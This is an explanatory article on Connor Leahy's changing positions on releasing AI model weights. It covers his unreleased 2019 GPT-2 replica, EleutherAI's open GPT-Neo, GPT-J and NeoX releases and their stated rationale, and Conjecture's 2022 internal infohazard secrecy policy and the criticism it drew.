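# Connor Leahy on releasing AI model weights, from EleutherAI to Conjecture

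## Leahy's 2019 copy of GPT-2 and his decision not to release it

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built language models and released them for free, and in 2022 he founded Conjecture, an AI safety company with strict rules on secrecy. Since 2023 he has publicly argued against releasing powerful models for anyone to download. Observers disagree about how much his views changed, and Leahy has denied that founding Conjecture marked a deep shift in his beliefs. His record on releasing models starts in 2019, when he was an undergraduate with his own copy of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI was withholding.

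### Weights and access

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it without its maker's permission, for instance by training it further on texts they choose. Open weights are weights that the maker has published for anyone to download. Once people have copies, the maker cannot recall them. A maker can instead keep the weights on its own computers and offer access to the model as a service. Users then send text in and get text back, and the maker can refuse a request or close an account.

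Much of the argument over release concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. People who fear that AGI will arrive before alignment is ready have reason to worry about publication itself, because a paper or a set of weights can help others build stronger systems. Information whose spread can cause harm is called an infohazard.

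### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the abuses it feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to give the field time to discuss norms for publishing such work.

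By May OpenAI had a name for the approach. Staged release means publishing smaller versions of a model first and larger ones later, while watching for harm. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give the timetable: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. (OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, and Leahy's posts use those figures.)

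Many researchers disliked the plan. The Gradient published an article titled *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research, found two recurring complaints. One was that OpenAI was using a warning to claim credit for a breakthrough, and the other was that copies would appear so quickly that withholding the model was futile. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two.

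### A copy from Munich

Leahy came close to confirming that. He was studying computer science at the Technical University of Munich and had taught himself machine learning in his free time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), his technical account of the project, he estimates that he spent around 200 hours on it, mostly in April and May, and €600–800 of his own money on building the dataset and testing the code.

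Training the model was expensive, but Leahy paid nothing because he had a place on a Google programme that lends researchers the company's specialised AI chips. The first chips he received had too little memory for a model of this size, and he told Shevlane that he had basically given up when Google's staff wrote to ask for feedback. He mentioned in passing what he had been trying to build, and they offered him a far larger cluster. He later valued the computing at about $43,000. Leahy guessed that someone at Google found the project funny. Aaron Gokaslan, a Brown University student who later used the same programme for his own copy, gave the more convincing explanation that Google was competing with the chipmaker Nvidia and wanted people to see large models running on its own hardware.

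Leahy (2019) published the technical post and a long essay, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*, on 6 June. He planned to release the weights on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to, and he asked readers to try. He favoured release because he thought text generators might push people to deal properly with false information online, which was already a problem. He doubted that automatic detectors would help much, since readers who relied on them would only be trusting a machine instead of their own judgement.

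Suspicion of OpenAI underlay Leahy's arguments. He told Shevlane that he had once admired the lab but now saw it as a big entity "hoarding information" out of corporate greed. He considered himself a "curious hacker" who distrusted authority and was drawn to whatever was off limits. He thought OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, which made copying it more attractive to someone like him but, he supposed, put off established researchers. He said that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same work with the same hardware.

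The model Leahy proposed to release on 1 July was the last unpublished part of his project. His training code, instructions for building the dataset and two smaller models were already online. One of those models was slightly larger than the biggest version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had published by then.

### The argument that changed his mind

Leahy had emailed OpenAI when he posted the essay, and the next day he had a video call with Jack Clark, who led its policy team, and some of the researchers behind GPT-2. According to Shevlane, Clark was friendly and gave more detail on possible misuse than OpenAI had published, including the Russian disinformation campaign around the annexation of Crimea. The call left Leahy with a better opinion of OpenAI and somewhat more worried about the model, but he still planned to release his copy.

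Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that studies how to build a superintelligent system safely, then called Leahy. He began by conceding most of what Leahy had been defending. He agreed that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, because a tool for producing babble is a minor concern compared with the far more powerful systems to come. But he argued that the developers of those systems would need time to make them safe, and would not take it if rivals punished every delay. Researchers were forming their habits now, he said, on models that hardly mattered. Even if the developer's objection was mistaken, a student who published a copy over it would teach the field that caution gets you overruled and laughed at.

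Leahy changed his mind at once. On 13 June, a week after the essay, he announced in a post, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, that he would keep the weights private. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself, but he no longer accepted the field's default rule, which he summed up for Shevlane as "publish everything or we will make fun of you." He did not want to become famous as the first person to break a better rule.

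The idea was not new to the debate. OpenAI's announcement in February had already described the decision as a trial run for publication norms, and when Leahy looked back two years later, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, he credited the argument to OpenAI. Shlegeris seems to have added the separation of the norm from the claim that GPT-2 was dangerous, which Leahy had never accepted and still did not accept in 2021. (By then he had also stopped trusting OpenAI, largely because of how it had handled GPT-2's successor.)

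One reader suspected at the time that Leahy had given in because important people were nice to him. OpenAI had already treated him courteously for an hour without persuading him, which counts against the simplest version of this suspicion. But Leahy greatly admired Shlegeris's institute, and that may have made him more willing to listen to Shlegeris.

The argument also requires a norm that people learn on a harmless model to carry over to a dangerous one. The harmless case might have the opposite effect, because researchers may take a laboratory's next warning less seriously if it raises the alarm and nothing happens. The GPT-2 episode cannot settle this, because the systems that Shlegeris had in mind did not yet exist.

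### How good the copy was

Leahy announced a replica of GPT-2 before he had properly measured it. The standard measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. At each position in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the word that comes next. With *N* words and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave the right word, on average, a one-in-ten chance.

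With help from OpenAI, Leahy obtained comparable scores on three standard tests and published them in his *Addendum* (2019). The last column below gives the previous record for each test, taken from OpenAI's February announcement.

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy | Record before GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

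On LAMBADA, GPT-2 assigned the right word a probability of roughly one in nine, while the copy assigned it less than one in a hundred. On all three tests the copy fell short of what researchers had achieved before GPT-2. That comparison is a little harsh, because some of the earlier models had trained on the same kind of text as the test, but Leahy clearly did not have a working equivalent of GPT-2. He did not think the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in February.

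Leahy explained that he had let training and test data mix and had used metrics whose mathematics he did not understand. The samples he had shown came from a model about halfway through training. He wrote that he had got cold feet and acted rashly. His training also differed from OpenAI's in several ways, partly because he had to guess at settings OpenAI had not published. Leahy believed the faults were easy to fix, and Rowan Zellers, who led the work on a similar model called Grover at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, largely agreed. Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data, and that he could have done much better with another month and more money.

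Given the model's low scores, withholding it was mostly symbolic, as Leahy acknowledged in a comment under his own post. He said it was supposed to be, as a signal of good-faith cooperation. He expected someone to eventually succeed where he had failed, and thought cooperation should be the default before that happened. He added that learning of the failure had at first tempted him to publish after all, since it removed most of the safety concern. In the *Addendum* he also gave a practical reason, that someone might use his weights as a "shortcut" to train a stronger model with less computing. That is possible, but he had not tested it, so the case for withholding the model rests mainly on the symbolic reason. The signal required little sacrifice, since he gave up some attention and a July release date, and it kept no working capability from anyone.

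### Other people's copies

In August, OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version and reported that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, and that none had publicly released a full-size copy. It concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible." Later that month, two Brown University students put a 1.5-billion-parameter copy online. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that if two master's students with no experience in language modelling could do this, so could many other people, and that such models were the best available way to counter machine-written text. They estimated that training cost about $50,000, which Google again covered. Unlike Leahy's copy, theirs came close to the original on most tests.

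The students had emailed some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice but got no reply, and they did not tell OpenAI's policy team what they planned. Leahy, who had publicly announced a deadline, got a call within a day. His publicity affected the Brown release, but not in the way he wanted. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google's staff were wary of more such attention and asked the students to publish quietly.

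In September a team at the software company Salesforce released a model of 1.6 billion parameters. Zellers's group then published the largest version of Grover, which it had been withholding, saying that comparable models were already out. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November and presented this as the planned end of its test case, though one of its employees admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far." Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that states and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe. Still, the evidence on how dangerous GPT-2 was fits Leahy's first essay better than OpenAI's fears.

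If Leahy's copy had worked and he had published it on 1 July, people would have had a full-size GPT-2 about seven weeks before the Brown students released theirs. That is the longest delay his restraint could have caused, and because the copy did not work, the real delay was close to zero. A rough calculation suggests why one person's decision matters so little here. Suppose that five groups can each publish a copy, and that each independently has an 80% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If one of them is certain to hold back, that chance rises only to about 41%.

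Any substantial delay required many people to cooperate, and some did. Shevlane judges the staged release a "partial success", with four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded something similar. The start-ups Hugging Face and AI21 followed OpenAI's schedule, and Google and Microsoft kept later models back. Shevlane credits part of this to corporate structure, since a company can stop its researchers from publishing and has a reputation to protect. Nobody had similar control over a student in Munich or Providence. The price of computing had kept the number of such students small, but it soon fell sharply. Willison noted in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch then cost around $20.

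## EleutherAI's case for releasing GPT-3-like models, 2020 to 2022

In mid-2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights private, sold access to the model and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence. Leahy had not released his copy of GPT-2 the year before, but this time he set out to build a model that anyone could download.

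The project began in July 2020 as a joke on a chat server. Leahy suggested that it would be fun to build a GPT-3, someone answered "This, but unironically", and he, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened their own server, which became EleutherAI. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI*, the members' own account of the group, that most early participants were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group turned down money and accepted only labour and computing power. Google lent it chips at first. Around the end of 2020, the cloud company CoreWeave offered hardware in return for an open model that its customers could use.

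EleutherAI released a dataset, the Pile, at the end of 2020, before it released any models. The Pile holds about 800 gigabytes of mostly English text from 22 smaller collections, with an emphasis on scientific and technical writing. GPT-Neo followed in March 2021, with up to 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-J-6B, with 6 billion, came out a few months later and was mostly the work of one member, Ben Wang. Leahy thought the model was about as good as the second-largest version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold. GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, came out in February 2022. Phang and colleagues count each of these models as the largest public English model of its type at the time, leaving aside an 11-billion-parameter model that performed badly.

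EleutherAI never reached its original target of releasing a model the size of GPT-3. In early 2021 the founders told VentureBeat that they might release a model similar to GPT-3 by August, but GPT-NeoX-20B has only about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. Meta released a model of GPT-3's size, OPT-175B, in May 2022.

### The argument of June 2021

Leahy later said that the members had started for fun and only afterwards asked whether the project was a good idea. EleutherAI published its answer in June 2021 as *Why Release a Large Language Model?* The essay treats AI safety as perhaps the most important problem there is, and argues that releasing a GPT-3-like model would, on balance, help with it.

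EleutherAI argued that safety researchers needed access to the weights of large models. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires the weights, and a commercial service returns only text. Small models are a poor substitute because some abilities appear only in large ones. Training a large model costs far more than most academics can pay, but experimenting on an existing one is much cheaper. EleutherAI also took seriously the possibility (10 to 30%, by Leahy's estimate) that the first AI powerful enough to transform society would be a scaled-up version of the same design. If so, researchers could study early versions of a dangerous system while those versions were still fairly harmless.

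EleutherAI was confident that GPT-3-like models were harmless enough to release because GPT-3 already existed and nothing catastrophic had happened. It accepted that people could misuse such models but thought that withholding another one would do very little to prevent this. It believed OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed that a simple, known design kept improving as developers made it larger. Anyone with enough money could now build a similar model, and EleutherAI's essay lists six large models from other developers.

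EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm. It thought that keeping the technology from them was futile and that society would do better to study it openly. The essay borrows a maxim from computer security, that a system is not secure merely because its workings are secret. It calls language models "Photoshop for text" and notes that nobody banned Photoshop to deal with faked photographs.

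EleutherAI said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a system might do. A quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, so the example left a very wide range of sizes undecided. But EleutherAI's reasoning implies a stricter limit, because its confidence came from somebody else having already built and used a model of the same size, which is only true for a developer who is behind.

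The essay does not address the argument that had persuaded Leahy in 2019, that publishing a copy over the developer's objection teaches the field to ignore caution. This may be because Leahy no longer believed caution was OpenAI's main motive. In May 2021 he told The Jim Rutt Show that the company had become far too commercial with GPT-3 and that most of the people he looked up to there had left.

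### How Leahy put it in interviews

Leahy made much the same case in his own name. He told VentureBeat that the price of convincing digital content was falling and that the trend "will not be meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not." He said that hiring a troll farm would be a cheaper way to spread extremist views. On The Jim Rutt Show he said that the most dangerous thing OpenAI had done was to tell the world that scaling worked. He also complained that OpenAI's closed model was holding up his research, because the effects he wanted to study barely appeared in smaller models.

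Leahy's forecasts explain why he worried so little about misuse. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038* (2021), he expected AGI within five to 15 years and considered bad actors much less of a danger than a powerful system that nobody knows how to control. If he was right, an early start on safety research was worth some machine-written spam. But speeding up AI also does more harm when timelines are short, because there is less time to begin with.

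By 2022 Leahy was running Conjecture, which kept its research private by default. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3* (2022), a podcast interview, he still defended EleutherAI's releases. He said the group had never believed that everything should be public, and that he strongly disagreed with loosely associated groups that did. EleutherAI had judged that giving researchers these particular models at that time would do more good than withholding them. He repeated the 99% figure and the quadrillion-parameter limit. He also conceded "downstream effects of EleutherAI that may not have been a good idea", but did not say which.

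Leahy went a little further in another interview that year, with Michaël Trazzi, an AI safety writer and podcaster. He said releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake. He did not think it was, but he did not consider people who disagreed unreasonable.

### How hard GPT-3 was to copy

The claim that the paper did nearly all the damage is partly about diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others. Ben Cottier, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, studied nine GPT-3-like models and in 2022 estimated what had sped up or delayed copies. His estimates are informed guesses with wide ranges and cover models from 2020 to 2022. "Settings" in the table are choices a developer makes before training, such as how strongly each example changes the weights. BLOOM is an open model the size of GPT-3, made by the research collaboration BigScience.

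| Event | Effect | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published GPT-3's settings | Computing cost saved by anyone copying it | 8% | 1–20% |
| EleutherAI reused those settings | Time saved on GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0–6 weeks |
| If OpenAI had published its training code | Time saved on GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| If OpenAI had published its training code | Time saved on OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
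| EleutherAI lacked a large enough dataset | Delay to GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |
| Outsiders gained access to the weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM | Progress on applications brought forward | 2 weeks | 0–2 months |

Cottier concluded that published methods had done more to spread GPT-3-like models than published weights had. Open weights let more people adapt a model to particular tasks, but he doubted that they helped anyone build a more advanced one. The first open models of GPT-3's size arrived about two years after GPT-3, when Google and DeepMind already had better models. He thought even an earlier release would have made little difference, because computing power and skilled staff were the main constraints.

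This broadly supports Leahy. It also fits his view that secrecy does little to stop rich organisations, since by Cottier's estimate the missing code delayed Meta by two weeks and the volunteers by two months. But neither EleutherAI nor Leahy showed how they arrived at the 99% figure, and some companies were evidently scaling up without OpenAI's encouragement. Two of the six models on the essay's list, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, came out before the GPT-3 paper.

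EleutherAI's own history is also evidence against the essay's claim that if volunteers can build such a model with donated computing, "just about anyone can." The volunteers used hardware time that Leahy valued in the millions of dollars. He told the Open Source Initiative that when they started, only a few dozen people in the world, all at large corporations, really knew how to train models of this kind. After 19 months the group had a model a ninth the size of GPT-3. A government or a large company could copy GPT-3, but in 2021 most people could not, and open weights would have saved them the whole cost of training.

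### Who causes the harm

Whether that matters depends on who would misuse the model. If actors who can train their own model cause 99% of the harm, withholding the weights can prevent at most 1% of it, so release hardly matters. Leahy's favourite example, the Russian government, is an actor of this kind. But EleutherAI's case required both that a few actors cause most of the harm and that those actors are rich enough to train their own models. It gave reasons to think that rich actors would get the technology, but none to think that the worst offenders are rich.

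Image generators provide a counterexample. According to the technical safeguards update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Offenders can do this without a state's budget because someone else has already trained and published the model. Language models may differ, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. EleutherAI's relatively weak models of 2021 and 2022 probably added little harm. But the essay's general claim about bad actors is too strong, and it would be a poor guide to releasing a more capable model.

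The comparison with computer security is also weaker than it looks. Engineers distrust secrecy because hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, and outsiders who find it can help fix it. But when outsiders find a flaw in an open model, nobody can correct it in the copies already downloaded, whereas a company that keeps the weights private can correct it for every user at once. EleutherAI's argument was stronger when it said that a commercial service costs a company little and lets it claim credit for safety.

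GPT-3's uneventful first year was good evidence that models of its size would not cause a catastrophe. It was weaker evidence about what else they could do, because people keep finding new abilities in a model after its release. Leahy said in 2021 that researchers had barely begun to explore what these models could do. He told Trazzi that EleutherAI had been the first to discover chain-of-thought prompting and had kept it secret for a time. In this technique, a model writes out its reasoning step by step, which often improves its answers.

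This kind of evidence also takes time to collect, and open models have since narrowed the gap with closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. A developer who applies EleutherAI's reasoning today has much less experience with comparable systems to rely on than EleutherAI had for a model well below GPT-3's size.

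### The charge that EleutherAI sped up AI

If OpenAI's great mistake was to advertise scaling, EleutherAI's popular project to build ever larger models in public might have repeated it. Anonymous critics made this charge in 2023, arguing that Leahy had contributed to a race by founding EleutherAI, and in particular by helping to bring about Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. They wrote that Stability AI's founder, who was active on EleutherAI's server, recruited much of the company's first team there. EleutherAI lists Stable Diffusion and BLOOM among the projects that its members started or contributed to. Meta also used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B.

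Leahy had answered an earlier version of the charge in his 2022 interview with Trazzi, where he said that it relied on hindsight. He said that people at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had understood scaling early, and that only the alignment community had been slow to notice. He also claimed that machine-learning researchers listened to EleutherAI's members about alignment because they built models, and that several professors who came to learn about scaling became worried about safety. According to Leahy, four of the five core members who changed jobs because of EleutherAI went into alignment.

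The first half of this answer is convincing for the largest laboratories, and Cottier's estimates support it. But it does not cover newcomers such as Stability AI, which was not one of the companies that already knew. A race can get worse because more developers join it, even if the leaders go no faster.

Trazzi tried to quantify EleutherAI's overall effect. He took the harm of publishing the GPT-3 paper as one unit and gave each of EleutherAI's effects an 80% range. His total ran from −1 to about +3.3, which he considered plausibly positive. He calculated it by adding up the ends of the ranges, though he knew this was not a valid way to combine probabilities, and the inputs were his own guesses as a sympathetic observer.

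His entries for the Pile, GPT-J, possible future releases and enthusiasm for scaling together range from −1.9 to roughly zero. The clear gains all come from researchers becoming interested in alignment, members moving into it, and the two communities having a place to talk. So even on a sympathetic estimate, the published models and data did slightly more harm than good, and EleutherAI's value lay in its community. But the community is hard to separate from the models. CoreWeave supplied the hardware on condition that the model would be open, and EleutherAI might have attracted far fewer people without models to build.

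### What researchers did with the weights

Trazzi's range for GPT-J allowed for some benefit to safety research, the reason EleutherAI had put first. By 2022 Leahy could point to examples of such research. David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University had used GPT-J in work on locating and changing individual facts inside a model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This work requires the weights because researchers have to find and alter the relevant numbers. Redwood Research, an alignment organisation in California, was using GPT-Neo models. Cottier expected wide access to models of GPT-3's size to at least double the amount of relevant research, though he made no claim about its quality, and he noted that a commercial service was enough for much of the research on model behaviour.

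EleutherAI was slower to produce such research itself. In October 2022, more than two years after its founding, Phang and colleagues still described its interpretability work as unpublished. Its output later grew, and it now reports over 200 papers and more than 100 million downloads of its models, although a download may be for a product or a hobby rather than research. In 2023 it released Pythia, a family of models, along with snapshots taken during training and the order of their training data, so that researchers can study how a model learns. Outsiders cannot do this through a service or with weights alone. Part of EleutherAI's current safety work is on safeguards that remain effective after users modify an open model, which are needed largely because developers publish weights.

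Recent assessments support a moderate version of the premise. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that some interpretability and alignment research needs direct access to a model's parameters, and that open weights let outsiders check developers' claims about safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists easier safety research as a benefit of open models and their irreversible spread as a risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* adds that companies with closed models often adopt techniques developed on open ones. This helps spread safety methods, but companies can also adopt methods that make models more capable, so Cottier's finding that open weights barely helped the leading developers may no longer hold.

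Researchers need access to weights, but a developer could provide it without publishing them, by giving copies to vetted researchers under contract. The anonymous critics thought EleutherAI should at least have given such researchers access first. Stella Biderman, the group's executive director, gave a reason for wider access in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a 2023 statement to a US Senate forum. She said that companies had suspended the accounts of researchers who tested their models' limits, and that outside audits that need a company's approval are not enough. Vetted access would meet the technical need that EleutherAI described in 2021, but it would meet Biderman's objection only if someone other than the developer decided who gets access.

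## Conjecture's secrecy rules of 2022 and the dispute over a change of mind

In April 2022 Leahy announced Conjecture with two co-founders, Sid Black (formerly the technical lead for EleutherAI's largest models) and Gabriel Alfour. Conjecture described its publication model as "non-disclosure-by-default", meaning that work stays private unless someone makes the case for publishing it. It would also review work internally for infohazards before sharing it. EleutherAI had released GPT-NeoX-20B, its largest open model, two months before the announcement.

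A reader of the announcement asked whether this was a change of mind. Leahy replied that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything, but he conceded that the new rule was "a bit of change". EleutherAI was a separate organisation and would continue its open work. Conjecture would not publish its models by default, though it might make exceptions after consulting outside alignment researchers. In the same discussion, he said he was still open to releasing larger models through EleutherAI, but that this was no longer a priority.

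Leahy defended the default by saying that nobody can take information back once it is out. "It's a one-way street," he wrote. Keeping information private at first gives people time to think, and they can still publish later. He said the aim was to make sharing deliberate, not as difficult as possible. EleutherAI had found this hard because its volunteers worked on a public chat server, where they had few ways to keep a discovery quiet.

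He also thought Conjecture would almost certainly make discoveries worth hiding. One of the main limits on a language model's usefulness is that it often fails to do what people want, so alignment research that fixes this also makes the model more capable. In his interview with Trazzi that summer, he imagined a researcher adjusting a network to make it easier to understand and finding that it had become five times more efficient. He compared the secrecy rules to a seat belt and expected to publish most of the company's interpretability work anyway.

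Leahy told Trazzi that he wanted a company where employees could worry about publication without hurting their standing. His example was DeepMind's 2022 paper Chinchilla, which showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. He had heard that DeepMind's safety researchers wanted to keep the result private and that colleagues who wanted to publish strongly resisted. This was hearsay, but it helps explain why Conjecture's written rules made secrecy so easy to request.

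### The policy of July 2022

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published on 29 July 2022, applied to employees, interns and collaborators. It covered only information that could directly speed up the arrival of AGI, and explicitly excluded anything that was merely bad for the company's reputation. It also did not cover the kind of misuse that OpenAI had feared from GPT-2, such as spam and disinformation.

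Conjecture gave five examples of information to protect. Three were code, techniques and theories that allow faster network training. The other two concerned methods that others had already published. Employees were not to reveal that Conjecture had used such a method to speed up training, or even that it was interested in doing so, because this would draw attention to the method.

The policy covered ideas, projects and collections of code. It set no rule for the weights of finished models. Leahy had stated the default for those in April.

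Every project at Conjecture had one of three secrecy levels. Only named individuals could know about a secret project. A private project was open to a group, such as the whole company or another alignment organisation, and a public project was open to everyone. Conjecture advised staff to use the private level sparingly because the boundaries of a group are vague.

When a project began, its leader and Leahy, the "infohazard coordinator", discussed what it covered, who already knew about it and which level it needed. Leahy had access to every secret and private project. Anyone could ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify any refusal. Work that could conceivably advance capabilities was to start as secret. Each secret or private project had an access document listing who knew about it and which details they could share more widely. Staff were to discuss these projects aloud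 and write down as little as possible.

To add someone to a secret project, a member spoke to the project leader and then told the other members, who could object. Leahy settled any disagreement and could veto a newcomer even if everyone else agreed.

Making a project more open was harder. A secret project became private only if all its members and Leahy agreed. A private project became public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Conjecture was considering four well-known alignment researchers as the outsiders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, but none had yet confirmed. Moving information back from public to secret was possible in principle, though Conjecture warned that it could attract more attention.

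Staff had to sign nondisclosure agreements, and anyone who deliberately broke the rules, including senior managers, would be fired immediately. Leahy decided whether a leak was deliberate, and had to explain his decision to the people who knew the secret. If he was the suspect, Alfour would decide, possibly with outside help. Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes, especially in the first months, so that people would report them.

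### The leak arithmetic

Conjecture justified these barriers between its employees with a short calculation. If each person keeps all the company's secrets with probability *p*, and people leak independently, then *n* people all keep them with probability *p*ⁿ. Conjecture gave the results for 30 people. The table adds a group of five, about the size of a small project.

| Chance that each person keeps the secrets | All 5 keep them | All 30 keep them |
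|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company "will leak out". The two lower rows support that conclusion, but in the top row the secrets would probably be kept, and Conjecture gave no evidence for any of the three probabilities. The chance of a leak also grows with time. If the 99% figure for each person covers only one year, the chance that 30 people leak nothing in five years is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%.

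The table assumes that people leak independently, which is questionable because colleagues share the same managers, habits and pressures. If one person's leak makes others more likely, the chance of no leaks is higher than in the table. In the extreme case where either everyone leaks or nobody does, the group is as reliable as each member, so 30 people who are each 95% reliable would keep the secrets 95% of the time.

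Separating projects limits what a leak exposes, but it doesn't necessarily make leaks rarer. Suppose 30 people work on six secret projects, five on each, and each person is 95% reliable. The chance that nobody leaks is 21%, whether each person knows one secret or all six. With separation, though, a leak exposes one project instead of potentially all six. Leahy was the exception, since he knew every secret and a mistake by him could expose any of them.

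### Objections and Conjecture's answers

A commenter from Lightcone, which runs the forum where Conjecture posted the policy, called it thoughtful but worried that requiring unanimity would slow decisions and that outside reviewers might stretch them from days to months. The commenter suggested giving each decision to one person, or asking reviewers to promise an answer within a month. Another reader noticed that a secret became harder to release as more people knew it. By the same arithmetic as for leaks, if each member independently favours release with probability 90%, five members all agree 59% of the time and ten members only 35%.

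Conjecture had partly anticipated this complaint. In one of its worked examples, an employee meets somebody with a relevant idea and may never get another chance to talk to them. The employee still has to follow the process, and Conjecture called the delay "a feature and not a bug". That is reasonable if a leak could be catastrophic. But the company acknowledged that sharing ideas makes alignment researchers more effective, and it believed that AGI was only a few years away. On that view, months of delay would significantly set back safety research too.

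The Lightcone commenter also worried that if only Leahy knew all the company's secrets, nobody could discuss its whole strategy with him, and thought at least two people should know everything. Conjecture had wanted the person in charge to have a complete overview of its work, but that does not address the worry that he would have nobody to check it with.

Some readers wanted clearer criteria, and one complained that the document described a process but, apart from the five examples, did not explain how to tell whether an idea was dangerous. This left much of that judgment to Leahy and the project leaders. The advice on honesty was also hard to follow. Staff were to admit, if asked directly, that they were observing a secrecy policy, but the accompanying tips advised them to usually avoid implying that there was anything to hide.

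The most severe criticism came a year later in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), by two anonymous authors, one of them a technical AI safety researcher. They argued that the policy concentrated an unusual amount of power in Leahy, even for a technology company. Employees might not know that some projects existed, so they could not judge the company's strategy or tell whether it was adding to the danger from AI. The two critics also doubted that the policy would last under commercial pressure, because Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it.

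The company's ownership supports that doubt. At launch, Leahy was the only board member, and he would have three votes if the board grew. The founders had a supermajority of the voting shares and intended to keep control indefinitely. This protected the policy from investors who might want to publish or sell something dangerous, but outsiders had no safeguard if Leahy changed his mind.

Secrecy also made the company's research hard to assess. In late 2022 Conjecture turned to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that reason in ways people can follow. The critics said the company was withholding details because of its infohazard policy and had not answered readers who asked for a concrete research path. They suggested showing the plan to a few trusted researchers. The policy already allowed outsiders on an access list, so Conjecture could have done this without changing its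 rules.

Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They said they had discussed their strategy openly with funders, anyone could debate them in public, and they would help create a questionnaire about safety plans for all AI organisations. These offers concerned strategy and safety plans, and would not have let an outsider check a technical result that the company was keeping secret. They also did not address Leahy's control over the policy.

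### Whether the policy lasted and spread

In *Conjecture*, a November retrospective on the company's first eight months, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) presented the secrecy policy as one of the company's achievements. Ben Pace, a reader who disagreed with parts of the policy, still called it "pretty thoughtful".

The company's website also carries a lightly edited version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022). It keeps the promise of a review every three months but drops a promise to revisit the rule about which projects should start as secret. It also removes the candidates for outside reviewer without naming others, although a later passage still refers to a list of "Trusted Sources". The reviewers were the only people outside the company with a regular part in deciding what to publish.

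The missing details about cognitive emulation suggest that Conjecture was still applying the policy in 2023. Outsiders would find it hard to judge how strictly, because a company that guarded many secrets would look much like one that had few. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down.

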